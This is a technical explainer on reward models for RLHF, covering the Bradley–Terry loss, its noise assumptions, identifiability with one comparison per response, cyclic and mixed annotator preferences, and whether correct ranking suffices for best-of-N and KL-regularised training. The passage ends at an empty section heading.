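# Do reward models need the Bradley–Terry objective?

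## What is a reward model, and what is the Bradley–Terry objective?

A reward model is a neural network, normally a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train language models to produce responses that get high scores. To train the reward model itself, they usually have annotators pick the better of two responses, then adjust the model until its scores fit those picks. The Bradley–Terry objective is the standard way to define this fit precisely. Its formula comes from a method for ranking items from paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

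After its first training stage, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the right name and then runs on into unrelated web text. Training a model to respond well requires a way to score its responses, but for most requests nobody can write down a rule that separates good responses from bad ones. A program can check a sum, but it is hard to imagine one that scores advice to somebody panicking about a presentation. People can still recognise the better advice, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use the reward model in place of the annotators while the language model trains.

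### From an annotation to a policy

Lambert gives two possible answers to the panicking user. The blunt one tells the user to practice, sleep, and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through, focusing on the one or two points the audience should remember. If an annotator picks the warm answer, the two form a preference pair, with the warm answer as the chosen response and the blunt one as the rejected response. For a rating, the annotator instead judges one response by itself and gives it, say, 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. When comparing responses, some annotators also record how strongly they prefer one, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred.

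*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, across 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The language model trained in this last stage is called the policy. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

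Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward model therefore has to learn from choices that sometimes contradict one another, which is one reason to start by modeling the probability of each choice.

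A reward model has nearly the same architecture as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and add a linear layer that turns the network's internal vector at the final token into a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. The network scores each of the two responses separately, and only the loss function compares their scores.

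### From the formula to the loss

Give every response a positive number u, its strength. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that response a beats response b to a's share of their combined strength:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{u(a)}{u(a)+u(b)}$$

A response of strength 3 thus beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network's output can be negative, whereas strengths cannot, so one writes u = exp(r) and lets the network produce r, the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives

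$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity inside it, the reward of one response minus the reward of the other, is the reward gap. (The logistic shape follows from particular assumptions about the noise in annotators' judgments.)

Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset of independent choices is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and a change of sign turns maximisation into minimisation. For one preference pair with prompt x, the loss is

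$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

and the Bradley–Terry objective is the average of this over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. Some values, with the gap always taken as chosen minus rejected:

| Reward gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
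|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The last column comes from differentiating the loss. Writing Δ for the gap and θ for the network's parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

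A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(Δ). This weight is the probability the model still assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. When the model confidently ranks a pair correctly, the weight is close to zero and the update is small. Widening a gap from 3 to 4 lowers the loss by only 0.03, while moving a pair from −1 to 0 lowers it by 0.62. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and rises towards 1 as the model scores the rejected response further above the chosen one. A mislabelled pair, which a good reward model will rank against its label, therefore continues to produce updates at nearly full strength. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, compares the effect to a search for hard examples but, slightly inaccurately, places the largest gradients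 at pairs with similar scores.

Besides the weight, the gradient contains the difference between two vectors. For the final linear layer, this is the chosen response's internal representation minus the rejected one's. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that two pairs with the same reward gap can therefore receive very unequal updates. For example, a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have nearly the same representation, so the pair produces a small update even though the reward model needs a large one.

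If many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction p choose a, the expected loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p. The best gap between the two scores, Δ, is therefore the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1−p)). If 73 annotators in 100 choose a, the best gap is about 1. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap in favor of the chosen response grows. In practice, the gap stays limited because one network has to fit all the pairs at once and developers usually stop after a single pass over the data.

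### Scores without an absolute zero

Add some constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x. The gap between two responses to that prompt becomes

$$\big(r(x,a)+C(x)\big)-\big(r(x,b)+C(x)\big) = r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

so every probability and every loss stays the same. A pair scored 2 and 1 has a loss of 0.313, and so does a pair scored 102 and 101. Since the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, nothing in the objective makes a 2 on one prompt better than a −5 on another. Doubling all the scores, by contrast, does alter the loss, because it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2. The objective ties down the size of the gaps and leaves the level free.

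To work around this, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the example answers their contractors wrote scored zero on average. It was a bigger problem for Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who wanted to combine several reward models in *Helping or Herding?* by, for instance, taking the median of their scores. The median is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero and removes the ambiguity. They point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses do not have this problem.

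### What people do with the scores

Whether the lack of a fixed zero point matters depends on how the reward model is used. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, which samples N responses to a prompt from a policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of responses to the same prompt matters, so C(x) doesn't affect which one is kept.

KL-regularised reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy π that maximises

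$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is a reference policy, usually the language model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the known solution in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels C(x), and they state as a lemma that rewards which differ only by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy. However, the size of the gaps between rewards now matters a good deal. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies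 the odds of the better response over the worse by about 7, and a gap of 3 by about 400.

The remaining use is filtering, in which a developer scores a large pool of responses and keeps those above a threshold as training data. The Bradley–Terry objective doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts, so a single threshold may admit poor responses to one prompt and reject good responses to another. Roitman warns that the absolute reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning and that decisions of this kind may need an extra calibration step.

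### How people judge a reward model

The quick way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, from nearly 3,000 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They preferred pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the rejected code, because annotator disagreement limits accuracy on older preference datasets to somewhere between 60 and 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between the two scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10.

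It takes more work to judge a reward model by the quality of the policy trained with it, for example by how often judges prefer that policy's responses to those of the policy before training. A reward model that scores well on a benchmark doesn't always produce a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on its harder benchmark and results from best-of-N sampling. But for policies trained by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, benchmark scores only roughly predicted which policies would turn out well.

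### The parts that an alternative can change

The Bradley–Terry objective is still the default in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it the most common objective for reward models, and Roitman writes that the pairwise formulation "dominates current practice". The training around it has changed more. The later stages of training now include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and some developers ask a language model for a written verdict where they once used a reward model. Many groups have also modified the loss, though in Lambert's account none of the modifications has become standard practice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry model is "not a necessary choice", since a reward model used to pick out good responses mainly has to rank responses correctly.

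The Bradley–Terry objective has three parts: the data are pairs of responses with a winner, the rewards enter the loss only through the gap between them, and the loss is the negative log of the logistic function of that gap. Each part can change without the others. For example, a loss that falls to zero once the gap exceeds a fixed margin can replace the logistic loss while the pairs and the gap stay the same. A per-response classifier still starts from the pairs but drops the gap, predicting from each response alone whether it won its comparison. A tie-aware model keeps the gap and adds a tie as a third possible label. Rating regression changes all three parts by training the reward model to predict an absolute rating, usually with squared error. When a regression model beats a Bradley–Terry model, the improvement may therefore come from the ratings rather than the squared error, and only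 an experiment that holds the responses and annotators fixed can begin to separate the two.

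## What does Bradley–Terry assume, and why can it work when each response is compared only once?

The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry objective rests on an assumption about why annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues derive the curve by assuming that every response y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r(x, y), the same for everybody. An annotator perceives each response's utility with a personal bias added, and always picks the response with the higher total. The same annotator would therefore make the same choice every time, and choices vary only because annotators have different biases. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases on any two responses follows a standard logistic distribution.

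Write δ for the bias. The annotator picks a over b when r(a) + δ(a) > r(b) + δ(b), which is the same as δ(b) − δ(a) < r(a) − r(b). A standard logistic variable falls below t with probability σ(t), so

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = P\big(\delta(b)-\delta(a) < r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

With three responses, the assumption about the differences looks inconsistent. The bias difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, and the sum of two independent logistic variables doesn't follow a logistic distribution. But these two differences both contain the bias on b, so they aren't independent. Sun and colleagues note that everything fits together if each bias comes independently from a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. (The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Statisticians use it for the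 largest of many random values.)

The noise also sets the unit of reward. If annotators' biases were half as large, the reward gap between the same two responses would be twice as large.

### Thurstone's model

A Gumbel distribution is an odd first guess for human error, and most people would start with a Gaussian. The difference of two Gaussian biases is again Gaussian, and if it has variance 1, the same argument gives

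$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. To compare it with Bradley–Terry, one first has to put both on the same scale, which means dividing the gap by about 1.7 before applying Φ:

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, rescaled |
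|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves never differ by more than one percentage point, but their relative difference is larger in the tails. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins about one time in 150 under Bradley–Terry and one time in 600 under Thurstone.

Choices on a single pair can't distinguish Bradley–Terry from Thurstone's model, because either can match any win rate by adjusting the gap between the two scores. With three responses, the models make different predictions. Suppose a beats b 73.1% of the time and b beats c equally often. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so a should beat c 88.1% of the time, while Thurstone's model gives 89.1%. Telling these apart would take more than 4,000 judgments of the same pair, and a preference dataset typically has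 one. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry's logistic curve to empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The exact shape of the noise is probably the least worrying of the model's assumptions.

Data can also follow Bradley–Terry without any annotators of this kind. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider pairs in which the chosen and the rejected response come independently from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋. A developer produces such data by having a strong language model write all the chosen responses and a weak one all the rejected responses. They prove that Bradley–Terry then holds exactly, with the reward

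$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. The fit is perfect, but this reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model. If the strong model writes longer answers, length will raise the reward.

### One comparison per response

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 for tournaments in which every player meets every other, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot arena, where users see answers from two language models and vote for one, is fairly close to such a tournament. In the arena data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 language models were compared in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least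 on the order of N log N comparisons, about as many as sorting N items takes even when every comparison is correct. The best known methods need N log³ N. For 130 models, these come to about 630 and 15,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, so the arena's 1.7 million are plenty.

In reward modeling, each response is a player and is usually compared only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 1.15 million. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because each new comparison adds two unknown scores.

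The comparisons also don't form a connected graph, which Fang and colleagues explain is necessary for a global ranking. In a connected graph, a chain of matches links any two players, but here the graph consists of N/2 isolated pairs. If each response had its own free score, maximum likelihood would push the score gap in every pair to infinity and couldn't relate one pair to another. It also couldn't score responses that weren't in the data, which is what a reward model is for.

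Sports analysts face the same problem with a team that has not played yet, and they predict its strength from features such as its line-up or its budget. Springall worked out this version of Bradley–Terry in 1973. Each player has a vector of features φ, and the score is a weighted sum of them, r = w·φ. Then

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(\phi(a)-\phi(b))\big)$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors. The unknowns are now the weights w, and their number stays the same however many responses there are.

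The two answers to the user panicking about a presentation can be described by two features, whether the answer acknowledges the worry and how many suggestions it makes. The warm answer has features (1, 1) and the blunt one has (0, 3). If an annotator picks the warm one, that is evidence that w₁ − 2w₂ is positive. Comparing two answers about a job interview gives evidence about the same two weights, so comparisons can be combined even when they share no response. A new answer with features (1, 3) gets the score w₁ + 3w₂ before anyone has judged it.

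Later statisticians replaced the weighted sum with smooth curves. Reward models replace it with a neural network. In place of the features, they use an embedding, which is a vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response. Fang and colleagues describe a general version in which a player's score is the sum of an individual part and a part that depends on features. A reward model sets the individual part to zero, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward, even if annotators prefer one of them.

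### The convergence theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit. Given enough comparisons, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry objective recovers the true choice probabilities, and from them the true reward up to an additive constant. They measure the error by a truncated KL risk,

$$R_B(p_0,\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} p_{0,k}\,\min\Big(B,\ \log\frac{p_{0,k}}{\hat p_k}\Big)\Big]$$

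where p₀ holds the true probabilities of the two possible outcomes of a comparison and p̂ the predicted ones. This is the usual KL divergence with each log ratio capped at B, so that one prediction near zero cannot make the total infinite. For n comparisons, embeddings of dimension d and a network of depth D, the theorem states that for large enough n

$$R_B(p_0,\hat p) \le C\,B\,D\,\varphi_n \log^2 n, \qquad \varphi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}}$$

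The conditions concern the reward, the choice of pairs, and the network:

- The true reward is a function of the embedding, and a smooth one. The number s (for Hölder smoothness) says roughly how many derivatives it has.
- Lopsided pairs are rare. The chance that one of the two outcomes has a probability below t is at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1.
- The network uses ReLU activations and has bounded weights, most of them zero. Its size grows with n at a prescribed rate.
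- Training ends close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

The convergence rate depends on d, the dimension of one response's embedding, because the same network scores each response separately. Sun and colleagues note that the rate would depend on 2d if the network took both embeddings together as input, so using the difference between two rewards makes learning easier.

The theorem explains less than it seems to about why reward models work in practice. If s = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is 4/(4 + d). Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound then takes about 11 times as much data when d is 10, and 2²⁵¹ times as much when d is 1,000, an ordinary size for a language model's embedding. Real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, presumably because the reward depends on a small number of directions in the embedding, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem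 also treats the embedding as fixed, whereas developers often train the whole language model along with the final layer.

The step from probabilities back to rewards brings in another difficulty. The bound on the error in the reward gap is

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big| \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{\hat p}}{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}\,\sqrt{\varphi_n D}\,\log n$$

with p₀ and p̂ now the true and predicted probabilities that the first response wins, p̃ some value between them, and Δ the gap. The denominator is there because the gap is the log-odds of the probability, and the log-odds have slope 1/(p(1−p)). Near 0.5 the slope is 4, so getting the probability wrong by 0.01 moves the gap by 0.04. Between 0.98 and 0.99 the same mistake moves it by 0.70. If nearly everyone prefers a, the data show that a is better but hardly show by how much. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare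 responses whose rewards are fairly close. Those are also the pairs that annotators get wrong most often, so the advice has a cost.

### When choices do not follow the formula

The theorem assumes that some true reward generates the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that even when no such reward exists, minimising the loss finds the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that if both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against that policy's responses, though not necessarily its win rate against any particular response.

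#### Cyclic preferences

Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. No assignment of scores can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁).

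If all three responses are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If y₂ instead makes up half the sampled responses and the others a quarter each, y₁ and y₃ are both compared with y₂ often, and y₁ usually wins while y₃ usually loses. The average win rates become 54% for y₁, 50% for y₂ and 46% for y₃. The reward model then ranks y₁ above y₃ because of how often y₂ was sampled, even though two thirds of people prefer y₃ to y₁. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence on the sampling policy arises whenever Bradley–Terry cannot fit the preferences exactly.

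Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss would not help here. Fang and colleagues point out that preferences must be transitive in any model where the win probability rises with the difference between two scores, including Thurstone's. For n responses, such a model has n − 1 free parameters, while a full table of win probabilities has n(n − 1)/2. With nine responses, that is 8 parameters compared with 36. Training on ratings would fail in the same way, because the model would still give each response a single score.

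Fixing this requires changing what the model outputs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response by a vector and computes the preference between two responses with an operation that changes sign when their vectors are swapped. Three responses whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle can then each beat the next. Munos and colleagues train a network that reads both responses together, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-person example, this policy produces each response a third of the time.

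How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1960s over whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but the example shows that a group can have them even if no member does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the response with the best average record misrepresents such a group. That seems right about representation, but best-of-N sampling has to return one response, and in a perfect cycle no response is a better choice than the others.

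#### Near-certain preferences

If everyone prefers y to y′, the log-odds of that choice are infinite, and so is the best-fitting reward gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty then has no effect. KL-regularised reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of y over y′ by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap means that the policy never produces y′, whatever the value of β.

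Unanimous labels can have this effect even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With one annotator per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so a model that could set each pair's reward gap independently would fit every preference as if it were certain.

In practice the shared network prevents this, because it settles on moderate gaps where similar pairs have contradictory labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of ordinary RLHF to the underfitting of reward models. They warn that direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, lacks this protection. A large enough reward model could lose it too. If some weighting of the features puts every chosen response above its rejected partner, scaling up the weights always lowers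 the loss, and only regularisation or early stopping keeps the gaps finite.

A different loss can solve this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with the probability of winning against a sampled response, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose y always beats y′, the two are sampled equally often, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. Then y scores 0.75 and y′ scores 0.25. With β = 0.5, the policy's odds of producing y over y′ rise by a factor of e^(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, whereas using the log-odds would make them infinite. Their method trains the policy directly, but a reward model can use the same idea with any loss that is minimized at a finite gap, although the developer can then no longer interpret the gap as log-odds. The problem hardly arises in best-of-N sampling, because a very large gap doesn't change the order of the responses.

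#### Annotators who differ systematically

The derivation treats biases as noise that is independent from one response to the next, but real annotators have stable tastes. Suppose half of them choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. The overall split is 50–50, and the reward model gives both answers the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

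Mixing annotators can violate Bradley–Terry even when there are no cycles. If half the annotators follow Bradley–Terry with rewards 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and the other half choose at random, then a beats b 69% of the time, b beats c 69%, and a beats c 74%. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a beats c would be the product of the other two odds, which gives 83%.

Small changes in the mix of people can also change which response gets the highest reward. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups: one prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If the first group contains 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, y₁ gets the highest reward, and a policy that only maximises reward always produces it. If the first group is slightly larger than the others, the policy always produces y₂ instead. The example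 slightly overstates the problem for RLHF in practice, where a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The fitted reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is only about 0.02, so with β = 0.5 the odds would shift by about 4%. Best-of-N sampling has no KL penalty to limit the effect of such a small gap.

No loss can recover the separate groups from pooled choices between two responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences behind the data requires rankings of three or more responses. With such rankings, a developer can fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each type of annotator, although Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses this way, but splitting each ranking into pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss discards the information that one person made all of those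 choices.

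## Is it enough for a reward model to get the order right?

The main argument that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary starts from what a reward model is for. Sun and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers use a reward model to find good responses.
2. To find the best of several responses, it is enough to know their order.
3. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same order as the true reward.
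4. The Bradley–Terry objective aims at more than this, because it also tries to get the probability of each choice right.
5. Therefore any loss that produces the right order will do, even if its scores mean nothing as log-odds.

They compare this with ordinary classification, where neural networks are often overconfident but people use them anyway because they usually pick the right class. The property they ask for is order consistency. In its ideal form, the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r agree about which of any two responses is better:

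$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The two prompts may differ, so Bradley–Terry doesn't meet this demand either when all pairs share a prompt, because of the free constant C(x).

Increasing transformations preserve order. But finding good responses may not amount to picking the best of several, because reinforcement learning uses the scores differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) offers a precise way to check this, by identifying which transformations leave the result unchanged for each use of a reward.

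### Best-of-N sampling

Getting the order right is enough for best-of-N. Suppose a policy produces three responses equally often, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Keeping the better of two samples gives an expected true reward of 1.444. Choosing with a reward model that scores the responses 0, 1.9 and 2 gives the same result, as does any other reward model that ranks them correctly.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in a formula. Let u be a response's rank among all responses to its prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the expected true reward at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

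$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This expression depends on the scores only through their ranks. The factor Nu^(N−1) is the weight given to each rank. All ranks count equally when N = 1, but the top 1% get about half the weight when N = 64.

So the order has to be right at the top, and a reward model can rank most pairs correctly without meeting that requirement. A model that gives its highest scores to a worthless 1% of responses and orders everything else perfectly still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. But 64 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one of the worthless responses, and 500 samples, the number Sun and colleagues use in their experiments, have a 99% chance.

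Real reward models seem to fail like this only occasionally. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all of them in code generation. Ordinary rank accuracy was about as good as their own measure of the top ranks at predicting where a cap on N would help. But one can't learn much about the top 1% from only 32 responses. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. The share of correct answers it selected peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by N = 256.

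The argument that order is enough is even stronger if the developer's goal is a high win rate, because win rate depends only on order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-N is statistically optimal for that goal if N is well chosen.

### KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Here the optimal policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so adding a constant for each prompt is the only transformation that always leaves it unchanged. Take the same three responses, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1:

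| Rewards used in training | Policy's probabilities | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Expected true reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0, 1, 2 (true) | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.066, 0.444, 0.490 | 1.424 | 0.209 | 1.215 |
| 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.105, 0.116, 0.778 | 1.673 | 0.416 | 1.257 |

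The rewards 0, 1.9 and 2 have the right order, but the middle response scores nearly as high as the best one. The policy then produces the two almost equally often, and its expected true reward drops from 1.575 to 1.424.

Weakening the penalty doesn't fix this. Lowering β to about 0.79 lets the policy move as far from the reference as it does under the true reward, but the expected true reward rises only to 1.470. Multiplying all rewards by two has the same effect as halving β, so tuning β can correct the scale of the rewards but not their relative spacing.

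No other spacing of the rewards can give a higher expected true reward than the true spacing at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. In the last row, the distorted rewards 0, 0.1 and 2 give a higher expected true reward than the true rewards do, but this is because they move the policy further from the reference. With a smaller β, the true rewards would reach 1.703 at the same KL divergence.

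As β goes to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the top response, so order is enough again. For larger β, the order of the policy's probabilities can differ from the order of the rewards. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves that the two orders match for any β if the reference policy is uniform or already has the right order, and otherwise only when β is small enough. For example, if the reference policy produces the worse of two responses ten times as often as the better one and the reward gap is 1, the better response becomes more likely only when β is below 0.43.

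None of this makes Bradley–Terry's spacing the right one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the Bradley–Terry gap between them is 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. They propose to train on

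$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a response to that prompt that counts as good enough. This function is increasing, so it keeps the order, but it flattens out above the reference value, and the factor of 10 becomes 1.01. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with both versions at several penalty strengths. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates at a given distance from the starting policy, according to judges that the training had not optimised against. The transformation left every within-prompt ranking as it was, so the improvement came from spacing alone. It also means that the spacing which Bradley–Terry supplied was not the best available.

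*InfAlign* (2024) adds that the best transformation of the reward depends on the reference policy and on what the developer does with the trained policy, such as best-of-N sampling. If so, there may be no single correct spacing between rewards for a reward model to learn.

### The right order guarantees some improvement

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a weaker claim that does hold for reinforcement learning. Call a reward rank-preserving if it scores a above b whenever a's true reward is higher. For any β > 0, the optimal policy for a rank-preserving reward then has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes that

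- the number of possible responses is finite,
- at least two of them have different true rewards,
- the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

The proof is short. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training changes the probability of response y. Its average under the reference policy is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r_{\text{true}},\, w\big)$$

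Since w is proportional to exp(r/β), it is larger for responses with a higher true reward, so w and the true reward have a positive covariance. Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to justify losses that tolerate mislabelled pairs but do not recover the size of the reward gaps.

However, a policy can improve and still be far from optimal. In the three-response example, the rank-preserving scores 0, 0.01 and 0.02 raise the expected true reward only from 1 to 1.007. The scores 0, 100 and 200 also preserve the ranking, and they make the policy produce the best response almost always, but its KL divergence from the reference is then 1.10. Subtracting that penalty leaves 0.90, which is less than the 1 that the reference policy gets without training. The theorem guarantees a higher expected reward, but not a higher value of the regularised objective that the developer set out to maximise.

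It also requires every pair to be in the right order. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and a reward model scores the responses 0, 3 and 1. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, yet with β = 1 the expected true reward falls from 1.67 under the reference policy to 1.30. Some other mistakes are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some errors even help a policy trained by policy gradient, and criticises ranking accuracy for treating all misordered pairs as equally harmful.

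### Learning the order from noisy labels

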